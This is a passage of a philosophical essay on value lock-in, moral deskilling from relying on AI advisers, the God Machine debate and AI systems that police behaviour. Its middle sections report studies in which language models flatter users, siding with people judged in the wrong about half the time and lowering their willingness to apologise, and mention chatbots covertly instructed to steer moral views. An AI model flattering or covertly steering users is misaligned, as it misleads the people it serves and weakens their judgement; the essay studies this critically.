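People might resist long before any of this became permanent. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which society passively comes under AI's control. People who feel their freedom is under threat often try to win it back, a response psychologists call reactance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers demanded limits on AI in 2023. Jedlička expects conflicts like these to lead countries in different directions, and thinks fear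 of advanced AI could change its course before it arrives.

Jedlička also concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently. Strikes work because employers need workers, and revolutions often succeed because soldiers refuse to shoot. AGI could remove both sources of leverage. Backlash is therefore a good reason to doubt that lock-in would happen smoothly, but it would offer little protection once a regime had automated its army and economy.

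New knowledge is the hardest threat for an institution to plan for. Popper argued that nobody can predict future discoveries, and this applies to the institution's own AI, so its founders can't check in advance that every discovery will leave their values intact. Finnveden and colleagues answer that the institution could avoid dangerous subjects or halt research. That might work, but only if the founders were willing to give up learning. If they wanted the institution's judges to keep thinking about ethics, they couldn't promise that the judges would never change their minds.

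### Whether some protections should be permanent

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that lock-in could preserve the defects in today's values and cut moral progress short. Yet many people who fear lock-in would still like to make the abolition of slavery permanent. If nothing is entrenched, a later tyrant can abolish every right and lock in something worse. People may therefore have to entrench some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in, which MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox.

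Permanent democracy and free speech would still let people change their values, unlike a permanent creed. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill compared his preferred approach to the US Constitutional Convention, which set up a process that left room for experiment. Finnveden and colleagues likewise see a case for institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Such institutions would also protect a long reflection from anyone who wanted to cut it short.

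The difference matters, but every process settles some questions in advance, including who takes part. The US Constitution barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the slave trade before 1808, and the enslaved people it harmed had no say. Anyone making one vote per person a permanent rule would also have to decide whether digital minds are people. If they are, whoever makes the most copies could win every election, but if they aren't, a society might permanently deny the vote to most of its members.

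AGI could also entrench a right more firmly than a constitution can. Germany's constitution forbids amendments that affect the principle of human dignity, but that rule works only while judges, officials and citizens go along with it. An AI system that commanded the police could enforce a right after everyone had stopped believing in it. It could enforce a creed in the same way, so anyone who captured the system could use it to impose their own beliefs, and mistakes in its instructions would be enforced too.

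Hanson's main objection to MacAskill's plans is that a central power strong enough to limit competition and protect debate might itself cause lock-in. Schliesser points out that China's Hundred Schools of Thought, MacAskill's example of a time when values were open to change, flourished while the country was divided among warring states. He would put more effort into institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse, though he doesn't recommend war.

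MacAskill also wants to spread power, so if AI development must be a joint project, he would rather have a coalition of democracies in charge than one country. If each of five members had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, and the risks were independent, the chance that all five would do so is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. In practice the risks might share a cause, such as the same surveillance technology, which would make the chance higher. The coalition would also have to stop outsiders from building rival systems, and MacAskill admits that its concentration of power is the main worry.

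How much harm a mistake does depends on what the protection forbids. A permanent ban on slavery rules out very little that anyone could later have good reason to want, but a permanent statement of which beings matter morally could do serious harm, because people have often been wrong about this. The animal program's founders could reduce the danger by making only a minimum permanent, such as a ban on cages, and leaving their heirs free to do more for hens. If they made their whole view permanent, including the belief that eating well-kept animals is fine, their heirs could never ban meat.

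Even a minimum standard can be mistaken. Suppose researchers later designed an enclosure that technically counted as a cage but spared hens the injuries they suffer in open barns. A permanent ban on cages would then force farmers to keep using the worse system. The founders could instead write "prevent needless suffering", but then whoever interpreted "needless" would have most of the power, and under AGI enforcement that would be a machine. They could also make the ban expire every thirty years unless voters renewed it. This would let people correct a mistake, but it would also let a generation that had learned not to mind cages allow the ban to lapse.

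## What relying on AI does to moral skill and character

A vote on the cage ban every thirty years protects hens only if the voters can judge the question well. By the second vote, many of them may have asked an AI assistant for moral advice on all sorts of questions since childhood. They could be worse at moral judgement than the founders because they have had less practice, or better because the assistant taught them patiently.

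### How practice builds character

The philosopher Shannon Vallor set out the argument for moral deskilling in a 2015 paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*. People acquire virtues by practising them, which requires real situations where they have to work out what to do. Each decision they hand to a machine leaves them one less chance to practise. If they hand over enough decisions, their moral skill weakens, and so do the virtues that depend on it.

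Cosmos Institute's *what does it mean to be human now* points out that, on Aristotle's view, nobody can simply install a virtue. Vallor adds that acting well takes "considerable interpretive effort and discerning attention" to the details of a situation. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) agree in *Rage against the authority machines* that this holds for every moral theory, since even someone who follows Kant or tries to maximise happiness has to see which facts matter.

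A man buying eggs for his mother, who lives on a small pension, has to notice that the hens' welfare and her budget both matter before he can weigh one against the other. If an AI assistant chooses the eggs for him, he doesn't have to notice or weigh anything. If he had asked it which consideration should matter more, he would at least have noticed the conflict between them.

Delegating moral choices to AI may not leave people short of practice overall. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, observes that law and government already spare people many moral choices they would face under anarchy. People in a country with courts, for example, don't have to decide how to punish a burglar. Being spared such decisions hasn't obviously made people worse at thinking about justice, and it may have given them time for other moral questions, such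 as how to treat animals.

Vallor's title also mentions upskilling, in which technology makes people more morally skilled. Green suggests that AI could do this by filtering out distractions, pointing out ethical issues that a person would have missed, and solving the easier problems so that people are free to work on war or hunger. His main condition is that the AI must not make people's decisions for them.

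Deskilling therefore requires that people learned something from the decisions they gave up and that nothing equally demanding took the place of those decisions. Upskilling requires that people spend the time they save on other moral questions, decide those questions themselves, and have some way of finding out when they decided badly. An assistant that describes how hens live and then asks the man what he wants to buy leaves the decision to him, but he may still never find out whether he chose well unless he visits a farm.

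Green compares moral life to flying. Airlines leave the uneventful parts of a flight to the autopilot but keep take-off and landing for the pilots, because those take the most skill. In the same way, most of us can avoid stealing on autopilot, but need our own skill to resist pressure to do wrong or to judge a complicated case. This division of labour assumes that the easy cases teach us little. But Aristotle compared becoming virtuous to learning to build, and builders presumably start with simple work. A child who never has to own up to breaking a cup may find it harder, as an adult, to own up to something serious. If small decisions train people for large ones, an assistant that takes over only the small ones could still do a lot of damage to their moral skill.

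Landes and colleagues argue that losing moral skill would matter even if the machine always gave good advice, because some skills are only useful, while others are valuable in themselves. They accept that someone who forgets how to read a map but becomes good with digital devices may have lost nothing important. But they don't think becoming a better cook or driver could make up for losing the ability to judge right and wrong. Vallor likewise writes that "we would be diminished as creatures" if we could not act justly without machines. The University of Cape Town's *From Transcendence to Dependence* (2025) connects this worry to an older idea, found in Aristotle, Kant, John Stuart Mill and Motsamai Molefe, that people have a duty to develop their faculties.

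None of this will persuade someone who cares only about the hens. The best practical reason to give that person for preserving moral skill is that the AI may be wrong or unavailable.

### Which lost skills matter

People have given up many skills without much regret. In *The Age of De-Skilling*, the philosopher Appiah (2025) recalls the myth in Plato's *Phaedrus* of an Egyptian king who refuses the gift of writing because it will make people forgetful. Writing did mean that people no longer needed to memorize epics, but it also made history, law and reliable science possible. Appiah therefore asks what kind of skill people are losing and what they get in return.

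He calls de-skilling "erosive" when basic mental abilities waste away with no compensating gain. One danger is that people lose abilities they seldom need but must have when something goes wrong. For example, a pilot who has spent thousands of hours watching an autopilot may freeze when it fails.

Researchers have measured some of these effects in medicine. After doctors had spent three months using an AI system that flags polyps during colonoscopies, their detection rate without it fell by six percentage points. Pooled data from 24,000 patients showed that the AI raised overall detection by roughly 20%. If doctors who had never used the AI found polyps in 30% of patients, for example, a 20% relative increase would take the rate to 36% with the AI, and a six-point loss would take it to 24% without it. With these hypothetical numbers, patients gain overall as long as the AI is working more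 than half of the time.

This calculation is hard to repeat for moral skill. In polyp detection, a laboratory can examine the tissue a doctor removes, so hospitals can find out whether the AI or the doctor was right, but a country has no such test for whether its AI assistants are right about how to treat hens. People have to check moral advice using their own moral judgement, which the advice may have weakened.

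A system can sometimes get by if only a few people keep a skill. The US Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigation by the stars because it feared that an enemy might jam satellite signals, and a few trained sailors may be enough to keep a fleet on course. Moral originality may be somewhat similar, since a society has never needed many moral thinkers like Peter Singer, as long as enough other people could recognise a good argument. But those other people need judgement too, and each person has to treat others fairly and be kind to their own children, which a skilled few can't do for them.

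Appiah is most troubled by what he calls "constitutive" de-skilling, the erosion of capacities that make us human, such as judgement, imagination and empathy. He sees these as daily practices, so a few experts can't preserve them for everyone else. The damage might be hard to spot, because people could learn to phrase their questions to suit the system and pick from the answers it offers without ever making a spectacular mistake.

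In 2026 Appiah returned to the subject in an essay on AI and moral character, which opens the first issue of a Microsoft AI magazine, The Humanist Review's *People & Technology*. The essay draws on Mill's idea that people's choices shape them. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill compared mental and moral powers to muscles, which grow stronger only with use. He argued that someone who does a thing merely because it is the custom makes no choice, and so does not exercise those powers.

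Mill's argument supports Vallor, but it also weakens the case against AI in particular. Mill thought most people in Victorian England took their opinions from custom. A woman who takes her view of hens from an assistant may be no worse off than her grandmother, who took hers from the village. AI should be compared with what people would otherwise have relied on, which for most people was never independent reflection on every question. An assistant could improve on the village by telling her what critics of her view believe, but it could also be worse, since in the village she might have met a neighbour who disagreed.

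People can also exercise judgement in deciding what to delegate. Someone who has thought about animals for years and then tells an assistant to buy only free-range eggs has made the kind of choice Mill wanted, and the assistant only carries it out. A child whose parents set up the assistant has made no such choice. Appiah notes that people can't lose skills they never had, so the worry for children is that they will never acquire them.

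### When an organisation loses the skill

Critics of Vallor's account have argued that technology does its ethical damage mainly by changing what organisations can do, and much less by preventing individuals from developing good character.

Suppose an animal welfare agency replaces its forty inspectors with cameras and a system that checks the footage against a list of offences. The former inspectors are as kind and perceptive as before, but the agency no longer employs anyone who might walk into a henhouse, notice a kind of suffering that isn't on the list, and refuse to sign the report. It has also lost the people who would have trained the next inspectors. The country is now worse at protecting hens, even though no citizen's character has changed.

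This can also happen much faster than a change in character. An agency can dismiss its inspectors in a year, whereas Vallor's process would take much of a lifetime. It is easier to measure too, because anyone can count how often the agency reports a problem that nobody had listed before.

The two accounts lead to different remedies. If individual character is the main concern, the animal program should look at schools and at how assistants talk to people. If institutions matter more, it should keep some inspectors and give them the time and authority to overrule the system. On this second remedy, Appiah cites a distinction between humans "in the loop", who take an active part in the work, and humans "on the loop", who only approve what the machine has already done. People who only sign off get out of practice, and they lose readiness fastest where the system works best. Appiah suggests regular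 drills, like a pilot's sessions in a flight simulator, in which staff have to challenge the machine.

Individual skill still matters despite the institutional critique. An inspector with full authority to overrule the system won't use that authority if he can't see what is wrong in the henhouse. Green fears that, as people hand complex abilities to AI, very few may remain who can tell when it is making a mistake. An agency would then have trouble finding qualified inspectors to hire.

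### Advisers that answer and advisers that ask

Some philosophers want to build AI systems, which they call artificial moral advisers, that make people morally better. Such a system could gather relevant facts, warn users about their biases, and suggest ways of looking at a problem that nobody has thought of. Landes and colleagues would call the result moral enhancement only if it improved people's motives.

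Landes and colleagues distinguish two ways of learning from someone else, deference and inspiration. In their example, Rahij can tell Sonja that it is raining, and she defers if she takes his word for it. Or he can point at the window so that she turns round and sees the rain, which they call inspiration. Sonja ends up with the same belief either way, but if she defers, her belief is only as good as her reasons for trusting Rahij. If she then finds out that he often lies, she has to doubt that it is raining, which she wouldn't have to do if she had seen the rain herself.

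An adviser that gives verdicts invites deference. A Socratic adviser, named after the philosopher who questioned his fellow Athenians about their beliefs, asks users what they think and why, and leaves them to reach a conclusion. Here is what each would do for a woman who wonders whether to buy eggs from caged hens:

| Part of the task | Adviser that gives a verdict | Adviser that asks questions |
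|---|---|---|
| Noticing that there is a moral question | She has done this already | She has done this already |
| Finding the facts | The adviser does it | The adviser supplies some facts and asks what else she needs to know |
| Seeing the other side | The adviser does it, if anyone does | She does it when the adviser asks her to |
| Weighing the hens against the price | The adviser does it | She does it |
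| Acting on the conclusion | She does it | She does it |

Neither design trains her to notice moral questions, because she had to notice one before she could ask about it. An adviser that raised moral questions unprompted would point out more of them, but she might then wait for it to raise them.

Losing access to a moral adviser should show whether its users learned from it. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, compares an abacus with a digital calculator. Expert abacus users can sometimes do a sum without the abacus by picturing the beads. People who use a calculator can multiply 1,237 by 456 in seconds, but probably can't without it. Landes and colleagues similarly expect that people who only received verdicts from a moral adviser would go back to how they were before, or end up worse, because they never understood the advice.

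Inspiration also has the practical advantage that it doesn't require a trustworthy source. In another of Landes and colleagues' examples, Rahij jokes that Sonja has messed up the statistics in her paper. He hasn't read it, but the joke makes her think back over her draft and find a real mistake. Similarly, a chatbot that understood nothing about ethics could still ask a question that led someone to a moral insight, so people can use such an adviser without first settling whether machines can have moral knowledge.

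But people's patience, knowledge and ability limit what they can learn this way. The woman can't work out by reasoning alone how many hens break bones in open barns, so she has to trust someone. A sensible adviser would give her the figures with their sources and ask her questions only about what to conclude from them. It would also have to accept that people sometimes want to buy eggs without discussing the ethics.

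Asking questions can influence people too. Whoever chooses between asking "Would you want to live in a cage?" and "Can your family afford to pay twice as much?" has some control over the answer. Researchers have shifted people's moral judgements by instructing chatbots to argue for one side, and people trying to steer social change could give a Socratic adviser a similar instruction without telling its users. Users might notice this less than an open verdict, because they would feel they had reached the conclusion themselves.

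The claim that questions improve people's motives also needs evidence, but Landes and colleagues offer mainly philosophical arguments for it. The closest experiments measured other outcomes. Reflective conversations with AI made people more aware that they might be wrong, and the effect lasted at least two weeks. Appiah describes a randomised trial in a large Harvard physics course, in which students learned more from an AI tutor designed to give hints than from an active class with a skilled instructor. He also mentions a study of Turkish high-school students that found no real gains from a tutor bot. A well-designed conversation can probably teach people to reason better about morality, but people can know what is right without caring enough to do it.

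### Going along with a machine's judgement

Delegating moral decisions to machines is a concern mainly if people heed the machines' advice. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do so, with 165 participants and eighteen variants of the trolley problem. In these dilemmas, someone has to decide, for example, whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In twelve of the eighteen, participants first heard an answer that went against what most people would normally choose.

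Some participants heard it from six actors on a video call, who posed as fellow participants and all agreed. Others heard it from what they believed was an autonomous AI system, but was actually a hidden assistant playing recordings in a robotic voice. Some of this second group heard only an answer, while others also heard one or two sentences of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm. A control group heard nothing.

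Venerina and colleagues scored how far people's answers were from a baseline, with lower scores meaning more conformity. The average score was 1.12 with the human majority, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with the AI that gave none. The two AI conditions differed by 0.8 standard deviations, which is a large difference. They conclude that an AI that gives reasons influences moral judgements about as much as a group of people does.

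However, their description of the score is confusing. They say the baseline came from the control group, which faced no pressure. If so, a low score would mean that people resisted the pressure, which is the opposite of conformity. The conclusion makes sense only if the baseline was the answer the actors or the machine gave. Even then, conforming isn't clearly a failure, because thoughtful people disagree about trolley problems and may change their minds when they hear a reason.

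Landes and colleagues warn that advice without an explanation encourages people to follow it blindly, which suggests that designers could reduce blind trust by having AI advisers give reasons. In this experiment, explanations made people more likely to follow the machine's advice. They may have understood the reasons and found them good, which would be a small piece of moral learning. Or a phrase like "the principle of double effect" may simply have made the machine sound knowledgeable. Researchers could find out by giving some people a learned-sounding reason that doesn't support the answer, and by checking whether people who heard a good reason can apply it to a new dilemma alone.

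### Advice that flatters

Most people who ask a chatbot for moral advice want help with everyday problems, such as a quarrel with a sister or a flatmate. The chatbot may tell them what they want to hear, a tendency called sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people.

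Cheng and colleagues gave eleven language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. Selecting only such posts exaggerates the contrast a little, because it sets the forum's approval rate at zero, and a second group of people would probably have sided with a few of the posters. The researchers report that the result also holds with other comparisons, such as the judgements of paid online workers. The models included GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, which newer models have since replaced, so the rate may be different today.

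The effect on people matters more here, and it doesn't depend on how common flattery is now. In two experiments, Americans imagined being the person at fault in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In a third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a model that either took their side or didn't. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

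| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right, after flattery | Willingness to repair, after flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

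Participants' letters to the other person showed a similar difference. After a disapproving reply, 75% of the letters included an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

The smaller effect in the live chat is the better guide to everyday life, because people know more about their own quarrels than about imaginary ones and have usually formed a view already. The live chat is harder to interpret morally, though, because nobody had settled who was to blame in the real conflicts, as thousands of strangers in effect had for the imagined ones. Some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. In those cases, a model that took their side would have been right, and one that criticised them might have persuaded them to apologise when they had done nothing wrong.

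The experiments also can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral reply for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. If criticism caused most of the difference, the results are fairly encouraging for artificial moral advisers, since a single disapproving message from a machine would have made people more willing to make amends.

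Flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This matters on Vallor's argument because seeing a quarrel from the other side is a moral skill, and quarrels are some of the best occasions to practise it. Someone who asks a flattering assistant about every quarrel misses that practice. Warning people doesn't seem to help. Participants trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

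People also rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality, and in the live chat they were 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering model again. Some called it "objective" or "honest" when it was only echoing them. So a company that trains its assistant on users' ratings has a reason to make it flatter them, even if the company doesn't want to influence anyone's morals. A Socratic adviser would have to compete with that assistant for users. In the animal program, a school could require pupils to use the Socratic adviser, but at home they could still ask the flattering assistant about their quarrels.

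### Testing a claim about years

Vallor's argument is about character, which takes years to form, but Cheng and colleagues measured intentions within minutes of a conversation, and Venerina and colleagues measured judgements within a single session. A person who feels less like apologising after one flattering chat may still apologise the next morning. The experiments make the argument more plausible because they show that people let machines influence their moral judgements, but they don't show that anyone's moral skill has declined.

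Research on other mental skills doesn't fill the gap yet. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) collected 584 empirical papers on harm from digital technology, but only 21 were about AI. Those 21 mostly concerned abilities such as critical thinking and creativity in adults and university students, and relied heavily on self-reports. The main searches ended in August 2025, so newer work is missing. The review looked only for harms, so it can't show whether the benefits are larger.

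The review reports that screens and phones often seem to do harm by taking time from other activities, which is also how delegation damages moral skill on Vallor's account. But it also cites analyses that found the overall effect of digital media on mental performance to be often trivial, and popular fears of "digital dementia" to be greatly overstated. Those findings are a reason to be cautious about predicting a collapse of moral skill.

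A proper test would randomly assign people to different kinds of AI assistant and follow them for years. One group could use an assistant that gives moral verdicts, another could use one that asks Socratic questions, and a third could use one that declines to give moral advice. Ideally, a fourth group would use no AI, but because more than a billion people use it, recruiting members for that group would be hard and retaining them would be even harder.

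The researchers would then have to test people on moral problems without their assistants, because otherwise the results could reflect the assistant's skill rather than theirs. The test should use new kinds of problem, so that people can't repeat advice they remember. It should be given twice, some months apart, because a skill that is merely rusty may return quickly once people have to use it again.

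It is hard to choose what to measure because there is no agreed list of correct moral answers. But people with very different moral views can agree on some signs of skill. Researchers could check whether participants notice a moral problem that nobody has pointed out, whether they can state the other side's case in terms the other side would accept, and whether their judgement stays the same when only an irrelevant detail changes. Questionnaires alone would favour participants who had learned from their AI assistants how to talk about ethics, so researchers would also need to observe behaviour, such as whether people keep a promise when it costs them money and they think nobody is watching.

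The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. For a difference of 0.1, which is small but could matter across a whole country, that is 1,568 people. If a tenth of the remaining participants drop out every year for five years, only 59% will be left, so each group has to start with about 2,660. Schools would want to assign whole classes, because pupils talk to one another, and classmates resemble each other more than strangers do. With classes of 25 and a modest resemblance (a correlation of 0.05), the numbers grow by a factor of 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. Three groups would then need about 17,500 pupils.

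Children and adults would need separate studies, because an adult who relies on an assistant for five years may lose some of a skill that took decades to build, while a ten-year-old may never build it. Even a study of this size would miss the danger to institutions, because an agency that has replaced its inspectors with AI can get worse at its job even if every pupil in the country passes the test. To measure that, governments could introduce AI inspection in some regions first, keep human inspectors in the rest, and send independent vets to both to look for suffering that isn't on the list.

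## Machines that guarantee good behaviour

An inspector or a vet can report a cruel farmer only after the hens have suffered. If a computer could stop the farmer from ever deciding to be cruel, the country wouldn't need the inspector, and it would matter much less whether people had lost their moral skill through lack of practice.

Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined such a computer in a 2012 article and called it the God Machine. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes it again and defends it against its most persistent critic, the Manchester philosopher John Harris.

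### What the God Machine would do

The God Machine would monitor every person's mental states and could alter them within nanoseconds, without anyone noticing. It would act only against gross wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. If someone was about to decide to commit one of these, or had just decided to, it would make them change their mind or forget the plan. It would leave petty theft alone, because Persson and Savulescu regard interference with freedom as bad in itself and justified only to prevent a greater evil.

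They don't expect anyone to build the machine. They want to find out whether the revulsion most people feel at the idea is justified. On their account, people who never plan a grave wrong would be as responsible for their good behaviour as they are now. Everyone else would lose a freedom, but one worth far less than their victims' lives.

A farmer with caged hens would probably notice no difference, since the examples all concern harm to people. To protect the hens, somebody would have to add cruelty to animals to the list of forbidden acts. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review borderline cases. But some acts, such as killing innocent people, would stay on the list for ever, and others would stay off it for ever. If members of the assembly were about to vote to change either group, the machine would change their minds too. The reason given is that democracies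 make mistakes, as when Germany elected Hitler in 1933. (In fact President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor, though his party had won the most seats.)

This is the most complete kind of value lock-in, because people couldn't even intend to undo it. If slaveholders had drawn up the permanent list in 1750, they would have forbidden murder, so the machine would have prevented armed slave revolts. But they might have classed flogging as discipline and allowed it.

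Harris adds, in *Moral Blindness* (2016), that a machine able to apply such a list would have to think for itself, and might reach monstrous conclusions. For example, it might decide that beautiful sights lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to be blind. This example is far-fetched, but any mistake in the machine's goals would affect every mind at once.

### The freedom to fall

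Harris made his main objection before the God Machine was proposed. Persson and Savulescu had argued in 2008 that a few people would soon be able to kill millions, perhaps with an engineered smallpox virus. They thought moral enhancement, such as a drug or a genetic change, should be compulsory if anyone developed a safe and effective form of it.

Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, answers with a line from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". People can know what is right and still not do it, and Harris locates freedom in that gap. He argues that if a treatment closes the gap by making wrongdoing impossible, doing right is no longer a choice, and people deserve no credit for it.

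Harris isn't against making people morally better. Parents and schools do this by teaching children to imagine how others feel, and education, public disapproval and law have greatly reduced racism. A drug that dulled hostile emotions might also dull some that are needed for morality, such as the horror people feel at someone who tortures a person they love.

The standard reply uses a thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. In Diéguez and Véliz's version, from *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?*, Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black also wants Smith shot, and has secretly arranged to manipulate Jones if he hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he still seems fully to blame.

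Persson and Savulescu reverse the case by imagining a mechanism in your brain that would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly. If you weigh the reasons and decide rightly on your own, the mechanism does nothing, and it would be odd to deny you credit because of it. If you do deserve credit, virtue doesn't require the ability to do wrong, and Harris's argument fails at that step.

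I think the reply succeeds for people the machine never touches. But the machine works unnoticed, so a man who has never killed anyone can't tell whether he is decent or it has corrected him a dozen times, and neither can his neighbours. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* makes a similar point, that people seemingly couldn't justify praising themselves or others for not committing gross wrongs. The man also loses the chance to learn from his own worst impulses. If he remembered wanting to kill his brother, he might be frightened enough to seek help.

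Harris also argues that a mechanism can take away freedom even if it never has to stop anyone. Suppose a government secretly cancels your passport, but you never try to travel. Or suppose a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her life becomes unbearable, and the machine swaps them for sugar pills. She dies naturally without ever trying to take them. Harris thinks that in both cases the person has lost a real freedom without finding out.

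The two sides are partly talking about different things. Persson and Savulescu conclude that someone who stays in a room because he wants to, unaware that the door is locked, stays freely. Harris cites John Locke, who held that such a man stays voluntarily but is not free to leave. Both can be right, because staying is the man's own act, for which he can take credit, even though he has lost the option to leave.

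The remaining question is how much the lost option was worth. A reasonable person might want a passport or a way to end unbearable suffering. Diéguez and Véliz offer a better comparison for losing the option to murder. Jane goes to buy chocolate in a shop that sells ninety-nine things. Another shop sells the same things and also rat poison, but Jane has no rats. It would be absurd to call her less free in the first shop.

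### Good upbringing and outside control

Diéguez and Véliz also point out that people with a good moral education hardly ever consider murder, yet nobody thinks them less free than criminals. Homicide has become much rarer in Europe over the centuries, as schooling, living standards and institutions improved, and Europeans haven't become less free as a result. A better character can even reveal new options. A woman who hates a rival may think her only choices are to leave town or kill the rival. If the hatred fades, she may realise she could also make amends.

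This is a good defence of education, and perhaps of some drugs, but not of the God Machine. The well-brought-up woman refuses to kill because of what she cares about, whereas a would-be murderer under the God Machine changes his mind because the machine has changed it for him. Diéguez and Véliz themselves accept that manipulation can limit or destroy autonomy if it bypasses a person's reasoning or happens without consent.

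Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, distinguishes freedom of action from freedom of choice, which Harris tends to treat as the same thing. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors condition Alex, a violent young man, to feel sick whenever he is about to hurt someone. He can still decide to attack people but can't carry out the attack, so he has lost freedom of action. If the doctors had removed his violent wishes, so that he never decided to attack anyone, he would have lost freedom of choice. The God Machine can take away either freedom, depending on whether it acts just before or just after a decision.

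Persson and Savulescu now accept that their machine isn't moral enhancement, because it doesn't strengthen anyone's motivation to do right, and that it removes the freedom, and even the ability, to do certain wrongs. Harris calls this a retreat, because in 2008 they wanted enhancement strong enough to ensure that nobody would cause a catastrophe, and now they speak mostly of motivating people. Persson and Savulescu still think the machine would be good, but for the sake of the people it would protect.

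### Freedom against victims

In a passage from their 2012 article, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Savulescu and Persson point out that the law already forbids serious crime, and argue that any loss from making it impossible "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". The machine would go further than the law, because someone can break a law and accept the punishment, but nobody could defy the machine. They think the horror of the acts justifies this.

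Harris also objects that the machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu answer that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as cheating on their taxes. With the worst wrongs, the wrongdoer may learn something, but the victim suffers for it. Here they quote Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who describes a couple abusing their small daughter and asks why anyone should come to know good and evil "when it costs so much".

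Harris holds that freedom is at least as precious as life, but doesn't fully explain why this applies to the freedom to murder. Pugh builds a better argument from *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), in which Harris insists that an agent must be able to act as well as decide. Under the God Machine, no murders will happen whatever anyone decides, so deciding not to murder makes no difference to the world. If living well consists in acting well, as Aristotle thought, people need their decisions to make a difference.

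That would be a serious loss if the machine controlled everything, but the machine leaves people to decide whether to lie, help a neighbour or visit their mother, and those decisions still have effects. Pugh adds that people need certain goods to live well, including friends, and that other people's crimes can take these away. Preventing murder might therefore enable more people to live good lives.

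The philosopher John Danaher argues instead that moral freedom makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse, so its value depends on how people use it. Suppose freedom doubles the value, good or bad, of whatever people do. A freely chosen murder is then twice as bad as a killing that nobody chose, so a machine that prevents murders removes some of the worst uses of freedom. It also takes some credit away from people who would have chosen not to kill, but few people deserve much credit for that today. A machine that forced people to give to charity would do more damage, because it would halve the value of each gift. On Danaher's view, the case for the machine is strongest when it forbids only a few acts.

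Another objection would apply even if nobody wanted to commit murder. Pugh describes the republican idea that being free means nobody has the power to dominate you. A slave whose kind owner never interferes is still a slave, because the owner could interfere at any time. People living under the God Machine would be in the same position towards whoever controlled it. An elected assembly would reduce this worry if it had full control, but the machine would overrule it on the permanent entries.

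Critics also have to avoid proving too much. Pugh mentions a US naval prison that painted its holding cells a particular shade of pink because studies suggested that the colour reduced aggression. The paint works without giving prisoners any reasons, and locking them up takes away far more freedom than the paint does. So critics need to identify a freedom valuable enough to outweigh the harm to victims, but not so valuable that protecting it would also rule out prisons and pink paint. I think the republican objection comes closest, because painting a cell doesn't give anyone access to every mind in the country.

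### Machines that act on people's behalf

People increasingly act through AI systems, so these systems could guarantee some good behaviour without reading minds, which nobody can do on this scale. The Cambridge philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold have asked whether powerful AI that is reliably aligned with human values would eventually have to police those values.

Whether an AI system limits only its own conduct or also polices people depends partly on what it is for. If a farmer asks an assistant to write a false health certificate for his hens and it refuses, it limits only its own conduct, because he can still write the certificate himself. A system meant to eliminate disease from the country's flocks would have a reason to watch the farmer as well. Refusal can also turn into policing if people have no other way to act. If the ministry accepted certificates only from AI assistants,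 and all of them refused to write false ones, no farmer could submit a false certificate.

A gentler arrangement would let each farmer choose between an assistant that can't lie and one that will do as he asks. Nobody would lose freedom against their will, and honest farmers could prove their honesty. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this could go wrong over generations.

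### How a moral AI could lose its users

In the model, two strangers meet once and play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose they are farmers swapping flocks, and each can honestly declare any disease or hide it. With the payoffs that Ao and Wu use as an illustration, each farmer earns:

| | Partner is honest | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer is honest | 3 | 0 |
| Farmer cheats | 5 | 1 |

There are two types of people. Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always cheat, which gets them 5 instead of 3 if their partner is honest and 1 instead of 0 if their partner cheats. Conditional cooperators get an extra 3 points of satisfaction when both sides are honest, which makes mutual honesty worth 6 to them. They therefore prefer to be honest with an honest partner but to cheat if their partner cheats. Nobody can tell which type a stranger is.

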